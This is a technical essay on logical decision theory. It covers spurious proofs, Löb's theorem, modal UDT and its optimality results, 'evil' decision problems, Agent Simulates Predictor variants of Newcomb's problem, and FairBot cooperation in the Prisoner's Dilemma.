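In Karl's game, the agents at least give up visibly. A later problem from the same line of research has only one agent, which finds a payoff for each action and confidently takes the worse one. Action 2 always leads to the middle outcome. Action 1 leads to the best outcome unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it leads to the worst. With payoffs of 10, 5 and 0, the world program is:

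```
def U():
    if A() == 2:
        return 5
    if PA proves "A() ≠ 1":
        return 0
    return 10
```

If PA is sound, any agent that actually takes action 1 gets 10. For example, a program that returns 1 without any reasoning gets 10, because PA would have to be inconsistent to prove that the program does not return 1.

The guarded agent takes action 2 and gets 5. To see why, let P be the statement "A() = 1 → U() = 0". The following argument shows that PA proves □P → P:

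1. Assume that PA proves P, and that A() = 1.
2. The agent has taken action 1 either because of the diagonal step or because it compared payoffs.
3. Suppose it compared payoffs. By assumption it found 0 for action 1, and from the code of U() it found 5 for action 2. It found no other figures, because a second payoff for either action would have refuted that action and triggered the diagonal step. It would therefore have taken action 2, which contradicts A() = 1.
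4. So the diagonal step returned action 1. This happens only if PA proves A() ≠ 1, and in that case U() returns 0.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds a payoff of 0 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, so it takes action 2. The order in which it checks the actions makes no difference.

P is true because the agent does not take action 1. The proof of P does not rely on proving A() ≠ 1, which PA cannot do, so the diagonal step does not block it. In every model where the agent takes action 1, the diagonal step makes it do so because PA "proves" A() ≠ 1 in that model. The same "proof" reduces the payoff to 0. The agent rejects action 1 because of a penalty that applies only when the diagonal step is triggered.

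An agent without an explicit diagonal step can fail in the same way. The original version of the problem uses a search that tries the best outcomes first, like the one Soares and Fallenstein describe. PA can verify that this search ends by the time it reaches the statement that action 2 pays 5, because that statement has a proof. If the search returns action 1, it must have found a proof that action 1 pays 10 or 5. Assume again that PA proves that action 1 pays 0. The two proofs together refute A() = 1, so the payoff is 0, and Löb's theorem gives the same result as before.

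The original problem is written in provability logic. *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains how to translate an oracle program into this notation: a letter replaces each statement about what the agent does, and a box replaces each question to the oracle. Let a₁ stand for "the agent takes action 1", and write ◇ for ¬□¬, which means "PA does not refute" or "true in some model". The payoffs for action 1 are then:

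- U() = 10 ↔ a₁ ∧ ◇a₁
- U() = 0 ↔ a₁ ∧ ¬◇a₁

The agent gets the best outcome, 10, if it takes action 1 and PA does not prove that it won't (◇a₁). For the program that always returns 1, a₁ is trivially true, so ◇a₁ reduces to ¬□⊥, which is Con(PA). PA therefore cannot prove that this program gets 10, although it does.

### Whether the choice is a mistake

In the problem with three outcomes, the agent seems to have had a better option. Had it taken action 1, there would presumably have been no proof that it did not, and it would have received 10. This weakens the defense that any agent does badly in some world. For any program, one can write a world that runs it and rewards only agents that act differently. The program loses in that world, even though a trivial program might win there. But it could not have done better by acting differently, because the world runs the same program, so the actions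 it rewards would have changed too.

"Presumably" is needed because this judgement relies on a kind of logical counterfactual that nobody has defined. *Third-person counterfactuals*, a post on how to judge whether another agent should have acted differently, turns the comparison across models into a definition. Under this definition, action a leads to payoff u if PA proves A() = a → U() = u and does not prove A() ≠ a. The definition assigns no payoff to an action if no model contains the action or if the payoff differs from model to model.

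The second condition prevents the earlier mistake about the program that always returns Low, in which a proof search credited Med with a payoff of 3. Under the new definition, the payoff for Med is undefined because the program doesn't return Med in any model. *Third-person counterfactuals* regards this as reasonable, because if a program always does the same thing, it can be unclear which parts of the world are copies of its decision and which merely have the same value.

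The definition also gives no answer in Karl's game, where PA proves no payoff for at least one of the actions. But in the problem with three outcomes, it gives 0 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The agent took action 2, so by this definition it chose optimally. The definition cannot reveal the agent's mistake because it uses the same models as the agent.

Excluding proofs about its own action therefore does not give an agent an unbiased picture of its options. The remaining models are those of PA in which the agent takes the action, and they need not resemble the real world. To consider an action, the guarded agent may have to imagine that arithmetic is inconsistent or proves its own inconsistency. The payoffs it finds are reliable if, as in Newcomb's problem, they do not depend on such facts.

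### Using a stronger formal system

The proof that the agent takes action 2 assumes that the agent and the world program both refer to provability in PA. Suppose instead that the agent uses PA+1, which is PA with Con(PA) as an extra axiom, while the world program still refers to PA. The agent then considers only models in which PA is consistent. Whether this fixes the problem depends on the order of the diagonal step.

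If the agent checks action 1 first, it gets 10. If PA is inconsistent, then so is PA+1, and the diagonal step returns action 1. PA can verify this, so it proves "if PA is inconsistent, then A() = 1". If PA also proved A() ≠ 1, it would prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove A() ≠ 1. PA+1 can prove this and has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it proves that action 1 pays 10, and the agent takes that action.

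**If the agent checks action 2 first, it still gets 5.** In this case PA proves "if PA is inconsistent, then A() = 2". Consider a model in which the diagonal step returns action 1. In that model, PA+1 proves A() ≠ 1, so PA alone proves "if PA is consistent, then A() ≠ 1". Since A() ≠ 1 holds in both cases, PA proves it outright, and the world program returns 0. The rest of the earlier argument also works for PA+1, so the agent concludes that action 1 yields 0 and takes action 2.

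Giving the second agent more consistency axioms does not help. As long as it checks action 2 first, PA can prove that it takes action 2 if PA is inconsistent, so the same argument applies. The first agent also fails if the world program refers to PA+1 instead of PA. The agent and the world then use the same system again, and the original proof applies with PA+1 in place of PA.

A commenter on *Third-person counterfactuals* suggested a similar change to its definition that would let the proof of a payoff use an extra true premise, as long as the premise does not rule out the action. This change can supply a payoff where PA proves none, but it cannot remove the 0 that PA already proves for action 1 in the original problem, because adding premises does not invalidate a proof.

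*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* describes another world with payoffs of 0, 5 and 10, where an agent that uses a series of increasingly strong formal systems does worse than a program that always takes the same action. This is consistent with the theorems that guarantee the best choice once the axioms are strong enough, because those theorems apply to worlds where the payoff depends only on the action, not on what anyone can prove about it.

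## Choosing when proofs give only bounds or nothing

The guarded agent compares exact payoffs, so it needs a provable payoff for every action. In Karl's game PA could not prove them, and both agents gave up. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* tells the agent to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair" in such cases, and it calls the agent's choice optimal only when the formal system proves that some action is best. But PA can often prove something useful about an action even when it cannot prove the exact payoff.

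### An error, a default value or a lower bound

Suppose a guarded agent has two actions. Action 1 yields 5. Action 2 yields 12 if a certain arithmetical statement S is true and 8 if S is false. PA can neither prove nor refute S, even with "the agent takes action 2" as an extra axiom. So PA proves that action 2 yields at least 8, but can't prove whether it yields 8 or 12.

| Response to the missing payoff | Figure for action 1 | Figure for action 2 | Result |
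|---|---|---|---|
| Stop with an error | 5 | none | no action |
| Assign a default value of 0 | 5 | 0 | takes action 1, gets 5 |
| Use the highest provable lower bound | 5 | 8 | takes action 2, gets 8 or 12 |

Stopping with an error makes sense if stopping does little harm or if someone can take over. In this example, stopping gives up a sure gain, since PA proves that each action yields at least 5.

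A reader of Slepnev's post suggested the default value. While deciding, the agent would add the axiom that an action has payoff 0 if no payoff can be proved for it. The reader argued that no value is privileged, so the unknown payoffs average out to 0. Slepnev agreed that this would work but was uncomfortable calling the resulting agent optimal. He noted that such worlds often come from games between players in different positions, for which he had no good solution.

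In the example, the added axiom conflicts with what PA already proves, because action 2 cannot yield both 0 and at least 8. The choice also depends on where zero falls on the payoff scale. If 10 is subtracted from every payoff, action 1 yields −5 and action 2 yields −2 or 2. The default of 0 now makes action 2 look better, although the differences between the payoffs have not changed.

An agent that uses lower bounds assumes that each action will give the lowest payoff its proofs allow. The highest provable lower bound for an action is the action's lowest payoff in any model of PA where the agent takes it. If action 2 paid 4 or 100 instead of 8 or 12, this agent would take action 1, which is certain to pay 5.

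The best-first search of Soares and Fallenstein ignores actions without a provable payoff as long as some other action has one. Here it takes action 1. It takes a default action only when it finds no provable payoff for any action.

### How the search for the highest bound fails

Lower bounds also help when a payoff is a real number that no proof can determine exactly. For example, the agent in *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* enumerates proofs of "A() = a → U() ≥ u", where u is a fraction, until it reaches a time limit, and then takes the action with the highest bound.

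This agent doesn't need the diagonal step. In the 5-and-10 problem, a spurious proof that action 10 pays 0 gives only the bound 0, which the agent replaces with the intended bound of 10 if it finds the intended proof before the time limit. A spuriously high bound can't mislead the agent either, because the bound it acts on is a theorem about the action it takes, and PA proves only true statements.

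The time limit can still affect the choice. Suppose the agent finds the bounds 90, 99, 99.9, 99.99 and so on for action 1, while action 2 pays exactly 99.95. The agent takes action 2 if time runs out after the third bound, but action 1 if it runs out after the fourth. A commenter on the post encouraged removing the limit and wondered whether the agent could compare two actions without naming any payoffs in its proofs.

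In the discussion of Karl's game, someone proposed an agent with a more powerful oracle and no time limit. The oracle can handle programs that repeatedly revise their answer, and it reports the final answer if there is one. The proposal seemed attractive because the agent had no diagonal step and could choose among infinitely many actions.

As Karl showed, this agent always returns an error. Let E be the statement "A() returns an error". If PA proved E, it would also prove every lower bound for every action, so there would be no highest bound and E would be true. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves E. This happens even in Newcomb's problem, where PA can prove both exact payoffs. PA still proves the intended bounds of 1,000,000 and 1,000, but it also proves every larger bound.

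A time limit prevents the failure, because the agent can then find only finitely many proofs, and one of their bounds must be the highest. A known maximum payoff also prevents it. Suppose no payoff exceeds 10 and the agent searches only for proofs of bounds up to 10. If PA proved E, it would also prove the bound 10 for every action, and the agent would take one of those actions instead of returning an error. E would then be false, and PA proves no falsehoods, so PA does not prove E.

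The diagonal step also works. If PA proved E, it would prove A() ≠ a for every action, and the agent would then take one of those actions. The participant who had proposed the agent conceded the point to Karl and saw no repair other than adding this step or something equivalent. Even a guarded agent should compare the limits of the bounds instead of looking for the largest bound, because a sequence such as 90, 99, 99.9 and so on approaches 100 but has no largest member.

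### When the provable bounds are too low

Using bounds cautiously lowers the agent's payoff in the world from *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, where action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if not, and action 2 yields 5. Suppose the agent searches proofs of any length, taking action 1 if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10" and action 2 otherwise.

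PA has no such proof. If it did, it could also prove that the agent finds the proof and takes action 1. It would follow that U() = 10, and hence that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5.

A program that always takes action 1 gets 10 in this world. PA proves only that this program gets at least 0, so anyone who judged it by PA's lower bounds would prefer action 2. The agent needs a stronger formal system. With Con(PA) as an extra axiom, the agent proves that action 1 yields 10 and takes it. Finding out how far such axioms can help in general requires an exact definition of the problems the agent might face.

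### Decision problems as formulas

This definition uses the language of provability logic, or GL, which is ordinary propositional logic plus the box. As *A primer on provability logic* explains, GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every arithmetical statement of that form. A computer can decide whether GL proves a given formula, although this can take very long for large formulas, so no oracle is needed to calculate the behaviour of an agent written in GL.

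Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, used GL to build "modal agents", programs that play the Dilemma after reading each other's source code. Benja Fallenstein adapted the idea to decisions in general with these definitions:

- A modal agent is a list of formulas A₁, …, Aₘ without variables, where Aᵢ means "the agent takes action i". GL must prove that exactly one of them is true.
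- A modal decision problem is a list of formulas P₁, …, Pₙ, one for each outcome from best to worst. They contain variables a₁, …, aₘ, to be replaced by the agent's formulas. Once an agent is in place, GL must prove that exactly one outcome occurs.
- A modal decision theory is a list of formulas T₁, …, Tₘ, one for each action. They contain variables u₁, …, uₙ for the outcomes, and these variables may occur only inside boxes.

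The condition about boxes means that the agent can ask what is provable about the world but cannot run the world, although the world can run the agent.

Putting a theory into a problem creates a circle, since the action depends on what is provable about the outcome and the outcome depends on the action. The *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* guarantees that such a circle has a solution if the variable occurs only inside boxes. For example:

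- p ↔ □p has the solution "true", which is Löb's answer to Henkin's question.
- p ↔ ¬□p has the solution ¬□⊥, which is Con(PA).
- p ↔ ¬p has no solution. Here p occurs outside a box.

Any two solutions are provably equivalent, so each theory takes exactly one action in each problem.

Modal UDT is the best-first search written as a modal decision theory. With two actions, two outcomes and action 1 as the default, it takes action 2 under this condition:

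A₂ ↔ ¬□(A₁ → U₁) ∧ [□(A₂ → U₁) ∨ (¬□(A₁ → U₂) ∧ □(A₂ → U₂))]

### Problems that reward only the action

A decision problem is extensional if any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. It is provably extensional if GL proves this. Writing **a** and **b** for two agents' lists of formulas, GL must prove

(**a** ↔ **b**) → (P(**a**) ↔ P(**b**)).

Every problem in which the agent's variables appear only outside boxes meets this condition. One example is the world that pays 10 if PA is consistent, because its box contains a contradiction and none of the agent's variables.

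A world that gives 10 if PA *proves* that the agent takes action 1 is not extensional. Consider one program that always takes action 1, and another that takes action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise. Both take action 1, but PA can prove this only of the first, so only the first gets 10.

Extensionality is one way to define a "fair" problem. Under this definition, the payoff may depend on what the agent does, but not on how it decides. One might hope that some decision theory does at least as well as every rival on all fair problems.

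### A fair problem that defeats a given theory

The LessWrong contributor drnickbone argued against this hope in *Problematic Problems for TDT*. TDT is timeless decision theory, a forerunner of UDT. In one example, a predictor offers Newcomb's two boxes and fills the opaque one according to what a simulated TDT agent does, whoever is actually choosing. A TDT agent reasons that its choice will match the simulation, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. An agent that follows causal decision theory works out that the simulated agent took one box, so it takes both and gets $1,001,000.

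The contents of the boxes are the same for both agents, and the payoff depends only on which boxes the agent takes. Defenders of TDT could complain that the predictor rewards irrationality, but drnickbone points out that causal decision theorists make the same complaint about Newcomb's problem.

Fallenstein turned the argument into a theorem about modal decision theories. Given any theory T with at least two actions and two outcomes, the construction of its "evil" problem has three steps:

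1. Let F(**a**, **b**) be a problem with places for two agents. It gives the best outcome if **a** and **b** take different actions, and the second-best outcome if they take the same action.
2. Find formulas **B** such that **B** ↔ T(F(**B**, **B**)). The fixed point theorem applies because T uses the world's formulas only inside boxes.
3. Let P(**a**) be F(**a**, **B**). Only **a** is left to fill in.

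An agent that follows T on this problem takes the action given by **B**, since step 2 is the equation for T's behaviour on P. Matching **B** gives it the second-best outcome. A program that always takes some other action gets the best. The problem is provably extensional because **a** occurs only outside boxes.

For example, let T be modal UDT with PA, and let the outcomes pay 10 and 5. The agent's action always matches **B**, so PA proves that the agent gets 5. If PA also proved that some action pays 10, it would prove that the agent does not take that action. But the best-first search would return the first action with such a proof, so the agent would take it and PA would have proved a falsehood. Since PA is sound, the search finds no proof of a payoff of 10. It then finds a proof that action 1 pays 5, and the agent takes action 1. A program that always takes action 2 gets 10.

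A reader of Fallenstein's result objected that the problem relies on a computational trick. To beat the victim, a rival that reasons must first work out what the victim does, so it must think longer. The rival wins because it knows more, and the victim could do equally well if someone told it what the rival decides.

Randomness only partly helps the victim. With two actions, an agent that secretly tosses a coin gets the best outcome half the time. But in another of drnickbone's problems, there are ten boxes, and the predictor puts the prize in the one that a simulated agent is least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered box if there is a tie. An agent of the simulated kind has at most a one in ten chance of winning, while a rival that can calculate the simulated agent's probabilities always wins.

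### Matching any rival with more axioms

No modal theory does best on every fair problem. But Fallenstein proved that for each provably extensional problem, there is a true axiom that lets modal UDT get the best outcome available to any agent. Fallenstein, Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares had already proved a version of this result for agents with a limit on proof length.

In a provably extensional problem, every agent that takes action i gets the same outcome, f(i). Let φ state that a program that always takes action 1 gets f(1), a program that always takes action 2 gets f(2), and so on. This statement is true, but PA may be unable to prove it, so the agent adds φ to its axioms. PA with the axiom φ proves a statement ψ exactly when PA proves φ → ψ, so GL can express the change by replacing each □ψ in the agent's formulas with □(φ → ψ).

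Let k be an action with the best outcome. The extended system proves that if the agent takes k, it gets f(k), because the agent would then act like the program that always takes k. The search stops at this statement, if it has not stopped earlier.

Suppose the search stopped earlier, on a proof that some action i leads to outcome j. The agent takes action i and, because the extended system is sound, gets j. The search goes from the best outcome to the worst, so j is at least as good as f(k). The agent gets the best available outcome in either case, even if the proof it acted on was not the intended one.

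*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* shows that modal UDT can do at least as well as a particular rival without the axiom φ, which specifies the whole payoff table. It needs only true axioms that settle which action the rival takes and what outcome it gets. The search then stops at the rival's action and outcome, or earlier at something at least as good. This also supports the objection about thinking longer, since an agent that can prove what its rival does can match it.

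Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff simplified the result further, as a comment under the same post reports. The designer does not need a special axiom for each problem and rival, only a strong enough consistency axiom. Write □ⁿ⊥ for a contradiction with n boxes in front of it. The available axioms are then:

| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ¬□⊥ | PA is consistent |
| ¬□□⊥ | PA does not prove its own inconsistency, so PA + Con(PA) is consistent |
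| ¬□ⁿ⊥ | the same step, repeated until there are n boxes |

These axioms are enough because every formula of GL without variables is equivalent to a combination of □⊥, □□⊥, □□□⊥ and so on, using "and", "or" and "not". The axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ makes the first n of these false, since each one implies the next. If the formula's boxes are nested at most n deep, the axiom therefore settles whether the formula is true. A follow-up to the comment credits this equivalence to the logician George Boolos and adds that the optimality result should also hold for modal UDT with the diagonal step.

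In the world that pays 10 for action 1 if PA is consistent, the axiom with one box is enough. The evil problem of PA-based modal UDT shows how a longer one helps. Solving the circle for that agent gives

B₁ ↔ □⊥ ∨ ¬□□⊥.

So the victim takes action 1 unless PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. PA cannot rule out this exception, because the exception holds in some non-standard models of PA. A new agent uses the same search as the victim and differs only in having ¬□□⊥ as an extra axiom. It can prove that the victim takes action 1, and therefore that action 2 pays 10, so it takes action 2 and gets 10.

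### How the two results fit together

The theorems look contradictory until one compares the order of "for every" and "there is":

- For every modal decision theory, there is a provably extensional problem on which some rival does better.
- For every provably extensional problem, there is an n such that modal UDT with the axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ does as well as any rival.

Changing n, the number of boxes in modal UDT's axiom, gives a different decision theory. Each version has its own evil problem, which is easy for a version with a large enough n, but no single n works for every problem.

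A designer could try to avoid evil problems by giving the agent all of these axioms at once. That agent would do best on every provably extensional problem written in GL. The theorem about evil problems would not cover it, because it would ask what follows from infinitely many axioms and so would not be a modal decision theory. But the same construction would still work in a richer language, where a world with an oracle for the agent's larger system could work out the agent's action and reward everyone who acted differently.

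The optimality result compares the agent with other agents in the same problem. It does not show whether the same agent would have done better by acting differently, which is a question about logical counterfactuals. The result applies only to provably extensional problems. This excludes the earlier problem with three outcomes, whose payoff depends on what PA proves about the agent. It also does not apply when a predictor reasons about the agent instead of running it.

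### What the agent has to take on trust

If PA is sound, every axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ is true, but PA proves none of them. Adding one to PA gives a system that still cannot prove its own consistency. The claim that the agent does as well as its rivals therefore rests on an assumption that the agent uses but cannot check.

If the designer chooses too small an n, the agent may miss a better action, as the PA-based agent did when it settled for 5, but any payoff it acts on is still correct. If the designer gives the agent a false axiom, it may act on an incorrect payoff. Suppose action 1 pays 10 if PA is inconsistent and 0 otherwise, while action 2 pays 5. An agent with the axiom "PA is inconsistent" proves that action 1 pays 10, takes it and gets 0. Its system is consistent, so a search for contradictions would not reveal the error.

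For a problem written in GL, the designer can find a sufficient n by counting nested boxes. The agent cannot confirm the resulting axiom, ¬□ⁿ⊥, through further reasoning. With this axiom, it can prove that the system whose axiom has one box fewer is consistent, but it would need another axiom to prove its own system consistent.

The same limit affects an agent that wants to build a successor that reasons as it does. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) write in *Understanding Trust* that Löb's theorem seriously hindered earlier work on such agents, which required them to prove that their actions met a given criterion. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that this obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities.

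## When a predictor reasons about the agent

In the versions of Newcomb's problem so far, the predictor ran the agent or a program that provably returns the same value, so it was never wrong. A predictor with much less computing power than the agent can't do this. It has to reason about the agent's code and look for a proof of what the agent will do. Let P() be such a predictor, which returns the number of the action it expects:

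```
def U():
    opaque = 1000000 if P() == 1 else 0
    if A() == 1:
        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
```

### Agent Simulates Predictor

Slepnev posted a version of this problem in 2011 under the name Agent Simulates Predictor. The agent has so much computing power that it can run P() to the end before it decides. The reasoning on both sides then goes as follows:

1. The agent runs P() and learns whether the opaque box is full.
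2. If the box is full, taking both boxes pays 1,001,000 and taking one pays 1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both pays 1,000 and taking one pays 0.
3. Taking both boxes pays 1,000 more in either case, so the agent takes both.
4. P() is too weak to run the agent, but it can follow steps 1 to 3, which are only a few lines long. It concludes that A() = 2 and returns 2.
5. The opaque box is empty, and the agent gets 1,000.

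Every inference here is sound, and P() predicts correctly. The agent's two conditionals, "A() = 2 → U() = 1,000" and "A() = 1 → U() = 0", are both true, the second because the agent doesn't take one box. But a program that always returns 1 gets 1,000,000 in this world, because P() can determine its action from its code. An agent too weak to run P() could also get 1,000,000 if it proved "A() = 1 → P() = 1" and P() proved that the agent would act on that proof. The strong agent loses because it also computes the value of P().

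The diagonal step doesn't protect this agent, because the step only applies when the agent finds a proof that it won't take some action. The agent derives its figure of 0 for one-boxing from the output of P(), without refuting A() = 1. The figure is still spurious, since P() returns 2 only because the agent takes both boxes.

When Slepnev listed the problem among the open questions of decision theory, one participant replied that the predictor might as well be a rock, since its output doesn't depend on the agent's decision and the problem simply stipulates that the rock predicts two-boxing. About thirteen years later, someone answered that the predictor reasons about this particular agent, which it expects to compute the prediction and then take both boxes, and that it would predict something else for a different kind of agent.

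The agent would do better if it never ran P(). One reader wondered whether the agent could prove that relying on any long proof leads to at most 1,000, and then choose a short proof instead. It could perhaps prove this, but its program would still find the long proofs and act on them. Slepnev attributed the failure to the existing versions of UDT, which "have no concept of 'stop thinking'".

Computing the other side's move can also be a disadvantage in bargaining. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* takes a game of Slepnev's from a paper by Soares and Fallenstein. A human and a UDT agent that can simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the amount they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. A human who knows about the simulation can write 9. The agent computes this, and its best reply is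 1.

### More computing power against stronger axioms

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, by the LessWrong contributor orthonormal, shows how a weak predictor can foresee what a much stronger agent will do if the predictor has stronger axioms. It uses PA as the weaker system and, as the stronger one, ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which prove that PA is sound.

The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent does. It fills the box if it finds a proof of one-boxing, and leaves it empty if it finds a proof of two-boxing or no proof at all. The agent uses the best-first search, with two-boxing as its default. The outcome depends on which of them has which system:

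| Predictor searches | Agent searches | Agent takes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| all PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to length N | one box | 1,000,000 |
| ZFC proofs up to length N | all PA proofs | both boxes | 1,000 |

Both results use the same lemma. If a program provably returns 1 or 2 within N steps, then ZFC has a short proof that the program returns 1 if and only if PA proves that it does. PA is sound, so the program returns 1 if PA proves that it does. Conversely, if the program returns 1, PA can prove this by retracing the run. The ZFC proof only has to show that this PA proof exists, without writing it out, so the ZFC proof's length grows roughly with the number of digits in N.

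Suppose the agent searches for proofs in ZFC. By the lemma, it can prove that if it takes one box, PA proves that it does, so the predictor fills the opaque box and the agent gets 1,000,000. It finds no proof that either action pays 1,001,000. If it proved that two-boxing pays this much, it would take both boxes and the predictor would leave the opaque box empty, so ZFC would have proved a falsehood. The agent therefore takes one box. The predictor can prove this in PA by retracing the agent's search, so it fills the box.

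Now suppose the predictor reasons in ZFC. It applies the lemma to itself and concludes that PA can prove whatever the predictor outputs. It doesn't yet know its own output, so it considers both cases. If it fills the opaque box, PA proves that two-boxing pays 1,001,000, and the agent takes both boxes. If it leaves the opaque box empty, PA proves that two-boxing pays 1,000 and proves no higher payoff for either action, so the agent again takes both. This argument is short enough for the predictor to find, so the predictor proves that the agent will take both boxes, and it leaves the opaque box empty.

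A commenter under the post raises a possible defence of the agent. PA can't prove that the predictor's system is consistent, so an agent that reasons in PA is arguably right to take both boxes. The commenter was still worried that PA proves that one-boxing pays 0 and does not prove that it pays 1,000,000. Proving both would at least have triggered a diagonal step.

### Making the prediction unprovable

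Nesov proposed applying the diagonal step to the predictor's output as well as to the agent's own action. His predictor tries to prove that the agent takes one box, and predicts two-boxing if it fails. The agent first searches for M steps for a proof that the predictor will predict one-boxing. If it finds one, it takes both boxes.

A sound predictor expects one-boxing only if the agent takes one box. So if the agent proved that the predictor expects one-boxing and then took both boxes, either its own system or the predictor's would have proved a falsehood. If both are sound, the agent finds no such proof within M steps. But it may prove the conditional "if I take one box, the predictor expects one-boxing", which is enough to justify taking one box. Nesov hoped that the agent would then decide early, by an argument simple enough for the predictor to follow.

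Slepnev asked whether the predictor would just predict two-boxing. Nesov replied that the predictor may establish only that the agent takes one box if the predictor expects it to, and need not be able to establish one-boxing outright.

Wei Dai objected that if the predictor does expect one-boxing, there is a proof of this that retraces the predictor's run. An agent that goes through all proofs up to a sufficient length must find it, so the diagonal step seems unable to hide the prediction without changing it. Nesov answered that M is tiny compared with what the agent could do, and that the agent finds the conditional proof and decides long before it could retrace the predictor's run.

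Wei Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world are opponents whose output it should make unpredictable. He thought this might be a "show-stopping problem". Nesov said he was not offering a complete decision algorithm. He suggested that an agent might make all sorts of facts unpredictable, as long as each remained provable from an assumption about the agent's own action, but he left open whether this is possible.

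Nesov's answer to the first objection seems right, but it depends on two short proofs that he didn't supply. The agent has to prove quickly that one-boxing would lead to a prediction of one-boxing. To do this, it has to show that the predictor's limited search would succeed, and an agent can take one box without there being a short proof that it does. The predictor also has to prove quickly that the agent reaches that conclusion and acts on it.

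The open problems Nesov listed included stating the proposal formally and proving that his agent and the predictor would both settle on one-boxing. More than a decade later, the participant who answered the rock comparison still counted Agent Simulates Predictor as unsolved.

### A predictor that looks for one proof only

Slepnev and his commenters returned to the problem under a later post, *Extensive-form games as a model of UDT*, where one commenter pointed out that a predictor that looks for a proof of either action is not fully specified. It might find no proof, and if the agent's action depends on the prediction, the result might depend on the order of the predictor's search. He proposed a predictor that looks only for a proof, up to length N, that the agent takes one box, and fills the opaque box if and only if it finds such a proof. He expected this to solve the problem the same way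 as FairBot, a program that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if it can prove that its opponent will.

Slepnev thought that a UDT agent would still take both boxes. He said that for FairBot-style cooperation, the agent must also search only for one-sided proofs. The commenter answered that this depended on how the UDT agent is built, and that if it searches for proofs, the problem is again spurious proofs. Slepnev agreed.

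Slepnev's claim holds for an agent that tries the best payoffs first and can search far enough to retrace the predictor's run. Suppose the predictor finds a proof that the agent takes one box. The agent can then prove that the opaque box is full and that taking both boxes pays 1,001,000, so it takes both, and the predictor has proved something false. If the predictor's system is sound, then, the predictor finds no such proof and leaves the box empty. The agent proves that the box is empty, takes both and gets 1,000.

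The agent that Slepnev had in mind would look like this:

```
def A():
    if PA proves "P() = 1":
        return 1
    return 2
```

This agent takes one box if it proves that the predictor predicts one-boxing, and the predictor predicts one-boxing if it proves that the agent takes one box. So if PA proves that the agent takes one box and the predictor predicts it, both happen. PA can verify this implication from the two programs, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent takes one box and that the box is full, and the agent gets 1,000,000. If the predictor's search is limited, the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for short proofs.

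The agent that compares payoffs would take both boxes if it found a proof that the opaque box is full, and for that reason it never finds one. The one-sided agent responds to such a proof by taking only the opaque box, so it gives up the $1,000 in the other box.

The one-sided rule isn't a general decision theory, though. If someone fills the opaque box for every visitor, the one-sided agent proves that the box is full and takes only that box, although taking both would have paid 1,000 more.

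The commenter compared his predictor to the one in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and the predictor considers what the agent would do on seeing a full box. Slepnev objected that an agent that takes one box when it sees the million may not do so in every case. The commenter replied that in this game it does, because the predictor foresees that reaction and fills the box. He thought a similar argument would work for a predictor with a high enough proof limit, if the agent was "not stupid".

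### Two problems that no modal theory can both win

The optimality result for modal UDT, according to which a strong enough axiom lets it match any rival, covers worlds that run the agent. It breaks down for worlds that ask what PA proves about the agent. Marcello Herreshoff helped to work out a simple pair of such worlds. Each has a good and a bad outcome, and the agent has two actions:

- World 1 gives the good outcome if and only if PA proves that the agent takes action 1.
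- World 2 gives the good outcome if and only if PA proves that the agent takes action 2.

A program that always takes action 1 wins in world 1, and a program that always takes action 2 wins in world 2.

**Theorem.** No modal decision theory gets the good outcome in both worlds.

An agent that follows a modal decision theory chooses its action based only on what is provable about its world. If PA were inconsistent, everything would be provable, so the agent would take the same action whichever world it was in. PA can prove this conditional for any given modal decision theory.

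Suppose some theory wins in both worlds. PA then proves that the theory takes action 1 in world 1 and action 2 in world 2, so it proves that the actions differ. But PA also proves that if PA is inconsistent, the actions are the same, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA would then be inconsistent, which is impossible because PA is sound.

Giving the agent more axioms doesn't help, because it still checks whether statements are provable, and if PA is inconsistent, they all are. In the evil problems, the agent lost because its axioms were too weak to prove what the world would do. Here the predictor can't rule out that PA is inconsistent, and it withholds the good outcome because of what the agent would do in that case.

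The theorem doesn't cover every program. For example, a program could compare the world's source code with a stored copy and return 1 for world 1 and 2 for world 2. It wins in both because PA can prove what it returns in these two short runs. This program responds to the text of the code, so it isn't a modal decision theory. It would also be useless in any world that its author had not listed.

### Cooperation by Löb's theorem

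The difficulties so far come from programs that predict each other. The same kind of mutual prediction can produce cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that read each other's source code. The older solution, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own, but defects if even one irrelevant symbol differs.

FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. It doesn't compare its own text with the opponent's. If PA is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates.

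When two FairBots meet, each waits for a proof that the other will cooperate, so one might expect both to search in vain. Let A and B be the statements that the first and the second FairBot cooperate. To avoid relying on any similarity between the programs, the proof treats them as separate:

1. □B → A and □A → B, from the two programs.
2. □(A ∧ B) → □A ∧ □B, because a proof of both statements gives a proof of each.
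3. □(A ∧ B) → A ∧ B, from steps 1 and 2.
4. A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

The two FairBots may use different programming languages and even different formal systems, but everything the argument needs must be provable in a system whose theorems both accept. In an extreme example from Barasz and colleagues, two FairBots cooperate even though one uses PA with the extra axiom "PA is inconsistent" and the other uses PA+1, which adds "PA is consistent" instead.

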